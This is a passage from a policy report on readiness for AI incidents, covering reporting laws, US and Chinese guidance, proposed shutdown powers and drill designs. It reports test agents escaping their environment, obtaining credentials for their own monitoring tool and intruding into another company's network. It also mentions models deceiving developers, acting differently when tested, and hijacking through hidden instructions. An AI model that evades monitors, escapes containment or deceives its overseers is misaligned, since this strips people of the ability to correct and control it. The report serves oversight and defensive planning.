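The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's law will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor might find out, before a company has an incident to report, whether it could respond to one.

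The EU has a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in May EU negotiators agreed to postpone them until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. Providers of general-purpose models still have to report.

### What the thresholds miss

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined whether rules like these would catch the incidents that matter. They applied eight criteria of their own to ten incidents, looked for where the classification failed, and then compared the results with the EU Act and SB 53. Because they chose the incidents themselves, the exercise can show that gaps exist but not how often a real incident would fall into one.

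Most of the legal triggers require harm to have already happened. SB 53, for example, treats the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to harm such as injury. The developer can see the theft but usually not what the thief does next. International health rules address a similar problem by requiring governments to report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues would do the same for stolen weights, for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and for a developer's loss of control over a model.

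By their reading, SB 53 requires a developer to report an incident regardless of harm in only one case, when a model deceives the developer to get around its controls. The July intrusion at Hugging Face injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it under SB 53 only if the agents' behaviour counted as such deception.

The laws also assess incidents one at a time. Gomez and colleagues cite the nonconsensual sexual deepfakes that users made with the chatbot Grok, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. A single image might rate as a minor or moderate harm, but millions of them are a severe one. EU rules already require banks to combine computer failures that share a cause.

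Those banking rules also have more practical thresholds. A failure can count as major if it affects more than 100,000 clients or a tenth of users, lasts more than 24 hours, reaches two or more EU countries or costs more than €100,000. A bank can check each of these within a day or two, while an AI developer would find it much harder to decide whether a chatbot had infringed a fundamental right. SB 53's thresholds are easy to check, but so high that a breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall below them.

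Some harms are ongoing, with no distinct start or end. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. An emergency declared on that figure alone would be permanent. Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from banks, which expect some fraud every month and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance.

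Suppose a developer checks a random sample of a million users each week and normally finds 700 with such signs. Chance alone would typically move the count by about

$$\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0007 \times 0.9993} \approx 26$$

A week with 720 cases would be within the usual variation, but one with 800 would be almost four times that variation above normal and worth investigating. The method can detect a rise without anyone having to guess its cause, though it would miss a harm that nobody had thought to count. It also treats the existing 700 cases a week as normal, even though the product may already be causing some of them.

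### Who can act on a report

Even a report that arrives on time may not help with the emergency. OpenAI's staff confirmed on 27 June that agents in a test were moving through its research network. If that had been a reportable incident, California's 15-day limit would have let OpenAI wait until 12 July, a day after the agents got into Hugging Face. New York's 72-hour limit would have required a report by 30 June, 11 days before that breach.

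But SB 53 does not give the officials who receive reports any power to stop a test. They could have phoned OpenAI and asked it to stop. To do more, they would have needed staff who understood the logs, as well as a legal power and someone on duty to use it. The British officials who wrote 12 actions after Exercise Alice also had the right information, but nobody assigned the work.

Hugging Face instead needed to compare its technical records with OpenAI's. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a workshop presentation, distinguishes reporting, which is a formal notice to a designated authority, from information sharing, which is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. A company can obey every reporting law without notifying the organisation its agents have broken into.

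Reports are more useful for learning between emergencies. Several organisations had agents misbehave in similar tests during 2026, and an office that received all their reports could have warned the next organisation. This too requires analysts, and permission to share information that companies would prefer to keep private.

### The American guidance for developers

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA (the government's civilian cybersecurity agency) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary advice for companies that train or test highly capable agents. It uses the term "super intelligence" where most people would write "AI". It focuses on "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator has set, but it also covers near misses.

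The agencies list ten practices in five stages. They match the failures of July closely:

| Stage | Practices | A failure in July that they address |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get the organisation and its staff ready | Agents on separate tasks could exchange messages |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; check and protect the monitors | Agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool |
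| Respond | Collect and analyse evidence; limit the activity and shut it down | Staff confirmed an alert and let the test continue |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before restarting the agents | Agents got out again a day after testing resumed |
| Report | Coordinate with those affected; notify the government; inform the public | OpenAI and Hugging Face spoke without comparing technical records |

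Rules written after one emergency can be too specific to it, as South Korea found when it hospitalized every COVID-19 patient. Most of this advice avoids that mistake. Companies should build ways to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly, which are useful whatever the agent is doing. They should give agents only the access they need and, where possible, discard computing environments after one use. They should also assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses, so that the controls do not depend on a list of known weaknesses.

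To prepare for incidents, the agencies recommend agreeing in advance on the signs of an incident and a way to score its severity, holding drills, and giving outsiders a channel for reporting what they have seen. The channel would have taken few resources to set up and might have helped in July. The severity score is less developed, and the agencies list it as an area for future work. Until they finish it, each company has to decide how severe an incident must be before staff urgently alert the chief executive.

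One recommendation, closer to a scenario-specific plan, is that companies write a policy setting out their response to defined scenarios and enforce it automatically where they can. Automatic enforcement is sensible for fast incidents, but an agent that behaves in a way none of the scenarios describe may not trigger it. The company then has to rely on a general means of stopping agents and on staff with the authority to use it.

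The definition of a control incident excludes actions that an attacker induces, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. This distinction helps in counting incidents, but responders may need days to learn whether an attacker was involved. A company with separate teams for the two cases could lose time deciding which team should respond. It would do better to stop the agent first and classify the event later.

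The guidance is also written for organisations that control the agent. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026), an opinion article, objects that this leaves victims dangerously exposed. The objection is fair, because a hospital whose network an unknown agent has entered can't shut the agent down or inspect its instructions. The hospital can use ordinary security guidance, which served Hugging Face well, but few hospitals have Hugging Face's resources.

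NIST had heard about some of these gaps before the summer. In May 2026 it held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants, and in November it published the findings as Internal Report 8621. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), its announcement of the report, lists the work still to do:

- update the government's standard guidance on cybersecurity incidents;
- explore new resources to help model developers get ready;
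- improve monitoring, the collection of evidence and the sharing of information;
- clarify who is responsible for what among the developers of a model, the businesses that deploy it and the people who use it.

The last item is probably the most urgent, because the others depend on it. If a bank's customer service agent starts moving money without permission, the bank can disconnect it, but the developer may have the records that explain why it happened and the ability to stop the same model at other banks. The bank and the developer need to agree in advance on who contacts whom.

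### China's emergency plan

China has instead added AI to an existing emergency system. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 calls for "mass monitoring and prevention" of AI security incidents. Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

In September 2025, a national standards committee, TC260, issued more detailed guidelines for companies that offer generative AI services. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, the guidelines sort security incidents, such as cyberattacks that use AI and tampering with a model, into ten categories and four levels of severity. They also set out what to do in each of the four phases of China's emergency law, which run from prevention to rebuilding.

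The advantage of this approach is that Chinese officials can use the same chain of command in an AI emergency that they use for floods. The weakness is that listing AI as a type of emergency doesn't explain how to contain a model. The paper, written mostly by researchers at Chinese universities, argues that existing rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security failures, and that preparation for catastrophes remains underdeveloped. It recommends that regulators require developers to test for dangerous capabilities and commit in advance to safeguards for each level.

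If such a test missed a capability, the safeguards tied to it would not start. The general emergency system would still exist, but its staff would be facing the problem for the first time. Britain was in much the same position in 2020, when it had experienced emergency managers but no existing mass testing system to adapt.

### When to treat a loss of control as an emergency

One of the most extreme AI incidents would be a loss of control, which Somani and colleagues define in their 2025 report for RAND as a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. They found no clear point at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on which capabilities or warning signs to watch for. Developers' own safety frameworks differ on how to escalate.

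Their recommendations mostly cover the parts of a plan. Governments and developers should agree on a definition and on criteria for detection, track large stocks of computing power, and protect employees who raise concerns. Developers should write escalation procedures, practise them, and prepare containment measures that are quick and flexible. These recommendations don't depend on how an emergency comes about, so they should transfer well, but they are too general for an official to follow during an emergency. The RAND exercises that Smith and colleagues reported in the same year instead tested officials against one detailed cyberattack.

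Both approaches rely on someone noticing an incident in time. Somani and colleagues warn that detection currently depends on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking, and that models may behave differently when tested. If an AI system gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed, containment might fail even with a good escalation procedure.

Gomez and colleagues offer something an official could use, at least for deciding when to involve other countries. Their eight criteria form a flowchart:

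1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, as they often do for military uses?
3. Is it one of the few types, such as stolen weights, that call for immediate escalation?
4. Does it share a cause with other recent incidents? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm has it done, and how severe is it on a five-point scale?
6. Does containing it require other countries' help?
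7. Would permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness other systems or countries share?

The answers lead to one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate a response, "alert" means that they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means that no international action is necessary. Of the ten test incidents, five came out as escalate, two as alert and three as discard.

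The flowchart worked best on sudden, severe events in which AI had an obvious part, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign, and less well where the facts were unclear. An official who can't yet tell whether AI caused a power cut, for example, may stop at the first question. Gomez and colleagues reduce this problem by allowing for degrees of confidence in the answer, but a country following the flowchart would still do well to ask for help before it was sure. The second question could also exclude a serious incident, such as a military AI system escaping its operators' control, however many countries it threatened.

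The flowchart also depends on data that somebody has collected and definitions that several countries accept, as Gomez and colleagues themselves emphasise. Without those, officials would be guessing at the answers to its questions. The flowchart ends with a decision to escalate, but no international body has the power to contain an AI system once that decision has been made.

### Proposed powers to shut down a model

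Of the laws already in force, the EU's comes closest to giving officials this power. The European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. These are market regulation measures more than emergency powers, and they may not apply to a model that a company is still testing privately, as OpenAI was in July.

American politicians have put forward several broader powers since the summer:

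| Proposal | What officials could do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (House of Representatives) | The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies | Bill introduced on 23 July |
| Senate draft | The federal government could block unsafe models | Draft under negotiation in September |
| California expert panel | The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency | Recommendations published on 18 November |
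| SAFE AI Act (House of Representatives) | The federal government could stop a model that posed a "serious and immediate danger" | Outline published on 19 November, with no bill text yet |

The first bill would also require developers to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). It would give the government the power to order a shutdown (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the newly elected members take their seats in January (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

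California may move sooner. Its governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with the legislature on shutdown powers and incident reporting. On 7 December, state lawmakers introduced bills that would require emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026). The panel also recommended cutting the 15-day reporting limit to 48 hours and requiring developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut them down (Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*, 2026).

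The demonstration may be more useful than the power to give the order. In July, OpenAI struggled to find every running version of its experimental models, and a government order would not have helped it find them faster. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) combines the two, and would require companies to develop containment procedures and have someone verify them. Being able to throttle a model is also useful, because officials will hesitate less to slow it than to cut off everyone who depends on it.

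All these powers depend on a company controlling the model. They would have no effect on copies of an open-weight model on private computers, or on a developer abroad that ignored the order. In those cases officials would have to rely on broader defences and foreign governments.

#### How sure officials should be

None of the published summaries specifies what evidence would justify an order. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for corporate risk managers, points out that "emergency" and "serious and immediate danger" are standards of judgement, not measurements. A simple calculation shows how much this leaves open. Shutting down a model is worth its cost if

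$$p > \frac{C}{e \times H}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the danger is real, $C$ is the cost of the shutdown, $H$ is the harm the model would otherwise do, and $e$ is the share of that harm the shutdown would prevent.

Suppose a shutdown would cost $50 million and the danger is an attack that would cause $5 billion in harm. If the shutdown would prevent 80% of the harm, it is worth ordering once the probability of an attack passes 1.25%. If it would prevent only 10% because copies of the model are already elsewhere, the probability has to pass 10%. If hospitals depend on the model, so that the shutdown would cost $500 million, the probability has to pass 12.5% even when the shutdown would prevent 80% of the harm. Two careful officials could disagree about whether to act simply because only one of them knew about the hospitals.

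A law can't set these numbers in advance, but it can require developers to keep a record of who depends on each model, so that officials at least know who an order would affect. It can also list a few events, such as an agent operating outside its test environment, that require a company to notify the government immediately.

### The danger of misuse

The main objection to emergency powers is that officials may use them for the wrong reasons. Before an election, a government could shut down a chatbot for giving embarrassing answers, or threaten to do so until the developer changed them. A threat might leave no public record. The risk grows as more people get their news and advice from a few models, because anyone who can switch off a model then has power over what people read.

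Officials could also misuse the power in good faith, by acting on a false alarm or on warning signs that somebody had staged. An attacker who knew which signs triggered a shutdown could imitate them to disable a model that hospitals or power companies relied on. Officials may also wait too long to stop a model, for example because they fear a lawsuit. During Hurricane Katrina, the homeland security secretary had a plan for catastrophes but never invoked it.

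The proposals include some safeguards. California's power would apply only when a company refused to contain a dangerous system itself (Johnson, 2026, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). This makes a politically motivated shutdown harder, because officials would have no grounds to shut down a cooperative company's system. It also slows the response, since officials have to ask, wait and establish that the company has refused. The SAFE AI Act outline describes its power as "targeted" and subject to due process (Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*), though what that means in practice will depend on the text of the bill.

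Officials need to be able to issue orders before a full hearing, because agents like those in July can spread within hours. But each order should lapse after a few days unless a court renews it, and the evidence should be published once it is safe to do so. Officials would have less to gain from inventing reasons if they knew a judge would soon read them.

Congress and the states would also have to decide whose orders take precedence. The SAFE AI Act would let states adopt stronger protections, whereas the Senate draft would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If both California and the federal government had shutdown powers, one could order a company to stop a model while the other asked it to keep the model running for a hospital or the army. Rescue pilots over New Orleans had a similar problem after Hurricane Katrina,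 when two headquarters gave them tasks without coordinating.

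## How can readiness for AI incidents be tested?

Most laws, guidance and plans for AI incidents are so new that nobody knows how well they will work. The easiest way to assess them is to check whether they exist, and the pandemic rankings were based largely on checks of this kind. In those rankings, a country's score for exercising its response plans correlated only weakly with its death toll.

### Rating countries from public documents

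In November 2026 an international organisation based in Beijing published ratings of how ready 24 countries are to govern advanced AI. For the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), researchers searched laws, official websites and other public documents for evidence on 22 indicators. One of these covers incident response. It rests on six yes-or-no questions:

1. Does an emergency plan cover AI?
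2. Do agencies have explicit arrangements for coordinating in an emergency?
3. Has the country held an exercise with an AI scenario since 2024?
4. Has it handled an actual AI incident since 2024?
5. Has it produced reviews of incidents, or improvements?
6. Are there records of restoring systems or checking that repairs worked?

The answers place the country in one of five tiers:

| Tier | Evidence required |
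|---|---|
| S | A plan and a review, plus either coordination or recovery, plus either an exercise or a real response |
| A | A plan, plus any one of coordination, review or recovery, plus either an exercise or a real response |
| B | A plan, plus any one of coordination, an exercise or a real response |
| C | A plan, an exercise or a real response |
| D | None of these |

A country in tier S or A has "relatively stable arrangements". About 40% of the countries reached that level for incident response. Sixteen of the 24 reached it for monitoring risks, but only seven for sharing information and holding exercises across borders, six for incident reporting, and five for controls on deployment, such as the power to suspend a system.

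The method avoids some faults of the pandemic rankings. The researchers do not average the answers, so excellent paperwork cannot make up for never having held an exercise or handled an incident. They distinguish adopting a rule from carrying it out. They publish no overall score for any country and warn that a "No" means only that they found no evidence.

The tiers for incident response still have the main weakness, because a country can reach tier A with a plan that mentions AI, a written rule on coordination and a single exercise, even if the exercise went badly. Similar criteria for pandemics would probably have put Britain in tier S in 2019, since it had a strategy, committees, Exercise Cygnus and a list of lessons, although it had not finished acting on many of them.

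Two other indicators are harder to satisfy with documents alone. A country reaches tier A for incident reporting only if its officials have received or handled a specific AI incident, and for deployment controls only if they have suspended, withdrawn or restricted a system. But a country where nothing has gone wrong cannot meet either condition, so a low rating may partly reflect good luck.

The most serious gap may be that the researchers count rules and reporting channels only if these mention AI, so general cybersecurity rules get no credit. Yet much of the response to the incidents of 2026 relied on ordinary security measures, and government effectiveness was a better predictor of pandemic deaths than any emergency plan. A country with an excellent computer emergency team could score lower on incident response than one that had only written AI into an untested plan and a rule on coordination.

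### What each kind of test can reveal

Checking documents is cheap and has its uses, because a country with no legal duty to report incidents will probably hear of fewer. Other tests cost more and show different things:

| Test | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Whether a plan, a legal duty or a contact list exists | Whether anyone can use it |
| Discussion exercise | Unclear roles, plans that conflict, missing legal powers | Slow decisions and faulty equipment |
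| Live drill | Errors under pressure, equipment that doesn't work | How staff cope when they are not expecting it |
| Drill without notice | Whether the people on duty can respond | Large-scale problems, since a big surprise drill is disruptive and may be dangerous |
| Red-teaming | Weaknesses that an opponent would look for | Anything the red team may not try or does not think of |
| Review after a real event | What people did when the harm was real | How they would have coped in other circumstances |

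In a discussion exercise, participants sit round a table and describe what they would do. Organisers usually compress time to cover more of the scenario, so nobody can learn how long a response would take. In a live drill, staff carry out their tasks in real time with their own equipment. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which exercises under pressure exposed errors that neither discussion nor normal work had revealed. At the River Bend nuclear plant, for example, a discussion would not have shown that the portable generators were faulty.

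Discussion exercises are still a sensible place to begin, because people need to know their roles before it is useful to time them. England's health service requires hospitals to test their communications every six months, hold a discussion exercise every year and a major live exercise every three years. An AI company could adopt a similar schedule, though it might need to repeat the live exercise more often because its models and staff change quickly.

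Red-teaming means asking people to act as the opponent, either by attacking a system or by attacking the reasoning behind a plan. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists to rank ways of improving AI security. Standards for top-level red-teaming came second for cost-effectiveness, and incident response playbooks came third. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming. RAND had the paper independently reviewed for that reason, but the ranking is still expert opinion, not a measurement of what red-teaming achieves.

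A review after a real incident has the best evidence, if the reviewers can get it. The independent investigators who visited OpenAI, for instance, examined the agents' behaviour but not the staff's decisions.

### Do exercises improve the real response?

There is more research on exercises for health emergencies than for AI incidents, but most of it is weak. According to *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises*, the United States spent well over $20 billion on health security in roughly the decade after 2002, but had little systematic data for comparing the programmes' results. Large emergencies are too rare for researchers to test statistically which preparations work.

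Skryabina and colleagues use a scale from education research that separates four effects of training: whether participants liked it, what they learned, whether they behaved differently afterwards, and whether the results improved. A questionnaire can cover the first two, but testing whether results improved usually requires a real emergency.

Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, looked for studies that could show public health agencies how to run better exercises. They found 15, of which ten described a single exercise. The evidence was often feedback from participants and reflections from the exercise's designers. Only six studies gave enough information to meet more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria. Chambers and colleagues describe the effect of exercises on real emergencies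 as an underdeveloped area of research, though they were not trying to establish whether exercises work.

A second review, *Hospital preparedness exercises for paediatric mass casualty incidents* (Baxter, Ahmed and Lee, 2026), was more encouraging about skills. It examined 17 studies of training for disasters that injure many children. Staff generally gained knowledge, skill and confidence, and some of the gains lasted six months. But the risk of bias was high to very high, and many participants dropped out. In one study the average quiz score was 49% before the training and 73% four months later, but only 14 of the 42 participants took the later quiz. People who had forgotten more may have been less likely to take it, which would have inflated the later average.

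In one of the 17 studies, an American children's hospital held a drill of about seven minutes every week for 26 weeks. Staff completed more of the critical actions over time, but they did not become significantly faster. Scoring only the actions would have missed the lack of significant improvement in speed.

*Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies* reports on four Swiss hospital pharmacies that each went through two live exercises at least four months apart. On average, they completed 69% of the expected actions in the first exercise and 84% in the second, and the time they took to assemble a crisis team fell from 23 minutes to five. After the first exercise, three of the pharmacies wrote a disaster plan and the fourth improved the one it had. The exercise seems to have been useful partly because it prompted this planning. The sample is small, though,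 and staff may have learned what the assessors were looking for.

The best-known evidence from a real emergency comes from Manchester. In March 2017, health organisations there used a new plan for distributing large numbers of casualties among hospitals, first in a discussion exercise and a week later in a live one. The live exercise simulated a suicide bombing and a shooting at the airport. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and 116 others needed medical treatment.

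Skryabina and colleagues surveyed health staff who had responded to that year's attacks and received 86 replies, 79 of them about Manchester. They also interviewed 21 of the Manchester responders. Staff who had taken part in an exercise felt better prepared than those who had not. They described following the plan they had just practised, adapting it as events unfolded and helping colleagues who had missed the exercise. Many stressed that it helped to have practised so recently.

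This is weaker evidence that training improved the response than Skryabina and colleagues suggest when they call it "strong objective evidence". They mainly measured people's perceptions, collecting them months later from those who chose to reply. Commanders were also more likely to attend the discussion exercise, and might have felt well prepared without it. The detailed accounts are still believable, because it is easy to see how a recently practised plan would help. But the attack closely resembled the scenario, so Manchester provides little evidence about whether exercises help when the circumstances are different.

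On this evidence, exercises probably make people better at the tasks they practise, at least for some months. Whether the organisation improves depends on whether it then fixes the problems they reveal. Skryabina and colleagues note that exercises and real emergencies repeatedly produce the same lessons, which suggests that organisations often fail to act on them, as happened after the Hurricane Pam exercise. A useful measure is therefore the share of faults found in one exercise that are gone by the next test.

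### Britain's National Capabilities Assessment

Britain now tests its general response capacity more rigorously than it did before COVID-19. The Cabinet Office's progress report, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), describes the 2026 National Capabilities Assessment as an internal review of how prepared the government is for its "reasonable worst case" scenarios, the worst versions of each risk that officials consider plausible. The review covered 23 response capabilities, and for the first time a dedicated red team challenged it, with support from the Government Office for Science.

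Unlike a checklist, this approach has officials assess capabilities against the demands of an emergency, so they can find that a capability exists but is too small. It also lets a red team challenge departments that overrate themselves. Before 2020, such a team might have asked what Britain would do if a new disease spread as widely as influenza but required contact tracing.

The team could do so only if it was free to question the scenarios as well as the ratings, and the Cabinet Office does not describe how it worked. The government is reviewing its national risk assessment so that officials consider several scenarios for each risk, but the changes will not begin until 2027. Until then, a capability could pass a test against one worst-case scenario and fail in an emergency that unfolds differently.

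The findings are also secret, which is partly justified because a list of the country's weaknesses would help an attacker. But outsiders cannot tell whether the government did well or has fixed what the assessment found. The Cabinet Office writes that it is "actively addressing the systemic findings", which is little more of a commitment than the 2020 claim that ministers had "acted on" the lessons of Cygnus. It has piloted panels of independent experts to examine preparations for the worst emergencies. These would be a better check if they published at least the number of serious gaps and how many remained a year later.

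Since a pilot in September 2024, officials have also assessed local resilience forums on capabilities ranging from evacuation to responding to cyberattacks and telephone network failures, and found gaps between local and national plans. Most of these capabilities would be useful in an AI emergency, whatever its cause. The Cabinet Office's report treats AI mainly as a long-term challenge and does not mention a test of whether officials could get a model suspended. Mengesha and colleagues suggest including AI capabilities in the national assessment, which would fill that gap.

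### The exercises at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies also hold exercises, but those that have attracted the most attention were about politics. Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, published by the news site Axios on 9 October, that senior executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately working through what would happen after a catastrophe involving AI. They thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water.

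The executives were rehearsing how to handle public and political backlash, not the technical response. According to Curi, the planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress so the companies could influence the laws that would follow. Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI said that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" and that it does not treat these as inevitable.

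Rehearsing what to disclose in an emergency may help a company avoid the kind of public anger that South Korea's government caused by its secrecy over MERS. But practising how to explain a disaster to Congress does not make an executive better prepared to stop one.

The companies may well hold technical drills that Curi did not describe. *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025), part of an assessment by the American advocacy group Future of Life Institute, lists "incident readiness exercises" among the requirements of Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic has also concentrated on testing whether AI monitors can spot sabotage, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). That tests only the first step, detection. In June, OpenAI's staff detected the agents but let them carry on. Neither company seems to have published how long it took to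 stop a model in a drill.

### A test that hides the circumstances

A company could measure its readiness with a drill in which staff know the kind of incident but not its circumstances. For example, a firm that runs a coding agent for business customers could tell its staff only that sometime in the next three months they will face an agent acting without authorisation.

An outside team writes 12 scenarios that differ in what the agent does, which system it uses, when it starts and how the first sign appears. The first sign may be an automatic alert, a puzzled customer or a telephone call from another company. The team draws one scenario at random and plants a harmless program that behaves like the agent, using invented customer records. A referee can halt the drill at any time, and staff have a code word that means "this is real" in case a genuine incident happens during the drill.

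In this invented run, the program starts early on a Saturday:

| Step | Clock time | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The program copies its first record | 02:10 | – |
| **Detect:** the engineer on call treats an alert as a possible incident | 02:52 | 42 minutes |
| **Reach authority:** the engineer gets through to a manager who may suspend the agent | 04:07 | 75 minutes |
| **Contain:** the program completes its last action | 04:31 | 24 minutes |
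| **Notify:** the affected customer receives a warning it can act on | 09:40 | 5 hours 9 minutes |

The program ran for 141 minutes, and the engineer spent 75 of them looking for a manager with the authority to stop it. If it copied 200 records a minute, it took 28,200, including 15,000 during that search. Halving the time to detect the problem would have shortened the run by 21 minutes. Letting the engineer suspend the agent alone, as Coast Guard crews could act alone after Katrina, might have shortened it by 75. A single pass-or-fail result would not have shown the difference between these two changes.

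The company could compare its response with OpenAI's 30-minute rule, which Axios also describes. The rule would have required a pause by 03:22, but the program ran for 69 minutes after that.

The drill should continue past 04:31, because a repair can fail, as OpenAI's first one did in July. A fixed script cannot test for that, so a red team should steer the program and spend several days looking for another way in after staff believe they have contained it.

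Repeated drills could also measure transfer. The firm would need comparable teams, some with a plan for one scenario and some without, because practice alone may make people faster. Suppose that teams without the plan take 200 minutes to contain an agent. Teams with it take 50 minutes in the scenario it was written for and 170 minutes in the others. Then

$$\text{transfer} = \frac{200 - 170}{200 - 50} = \frac{30}{150} = 20\%$$

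If harm grows steadily with time, that figure is above the break-even point of about 14% in the earlier example, so the specific plan would be worth more than general capacity. A few drills would give only a rough figure, since one slow night could change it a lot, but even that would be more useful than the guesses planners have to rely on now.

### How participants could game it

The simplest way for a company to do well in a drill is to find out the date and put its best engineers on duty. Choosing the date at random and telling only the referee and one or two executives makes this difficult. The testers can also compare staffing on the night of the drill with staffing on an ordinary weekend. All three of OpenAI's alerts came at weekends, so drills held only on weekday afternoons are weak evidence that a company is ready.

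Staff might learn to recognise the drill instead of the danger. If the invented customers in drills always have similar names, an engineer can set an alarm for those names and detect every drill within seconds. Testers should therefore change the details each time and never reuse a scenario that staff have seen.

Managers could also misreport response times. They might record an incident as detected only once someone senior has joined the call, which hides the time spent finding someone with the authority to act. They might also record it as contained when they order the agent stopped rather than when it actually stops. The testers should take every time from their own logs and date containment from the last successful action by any copy of the agent, because staff can overlook a copy, as OpenAI's staff did in July.

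If drills measure only speed, a company does best by shutting everything down at the first alert. But a company that can stop a dangerous agent in ten minutes is still poorly prepared if it also cuts off a hospital twice a month. Some drills should therefore be false alarms, in which an agent does something odd but permitted, and the testers should record how many customers lose service.

A quick warning with no useful information would score well on a test that measures only the time to notify. On such a test, the fruitless conversation between OpenAI and Hugging Face on 17 July would have counted as prompt contact. To check whether a warning is useful, an outside organisation can play the victim and report whether it learned enough to act, for example which passwords to replace.

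The more that depends on a drill's result, the more incentive companies have to cheat. If a regulator fined them for responding slowly, they would choose easy scenarios and discourage staff from reporting mistakes. The regulator would do better to let outsiders choose the scenarios, accept a poor first result, and penalise a company only if the same fault is still there at the next drill.
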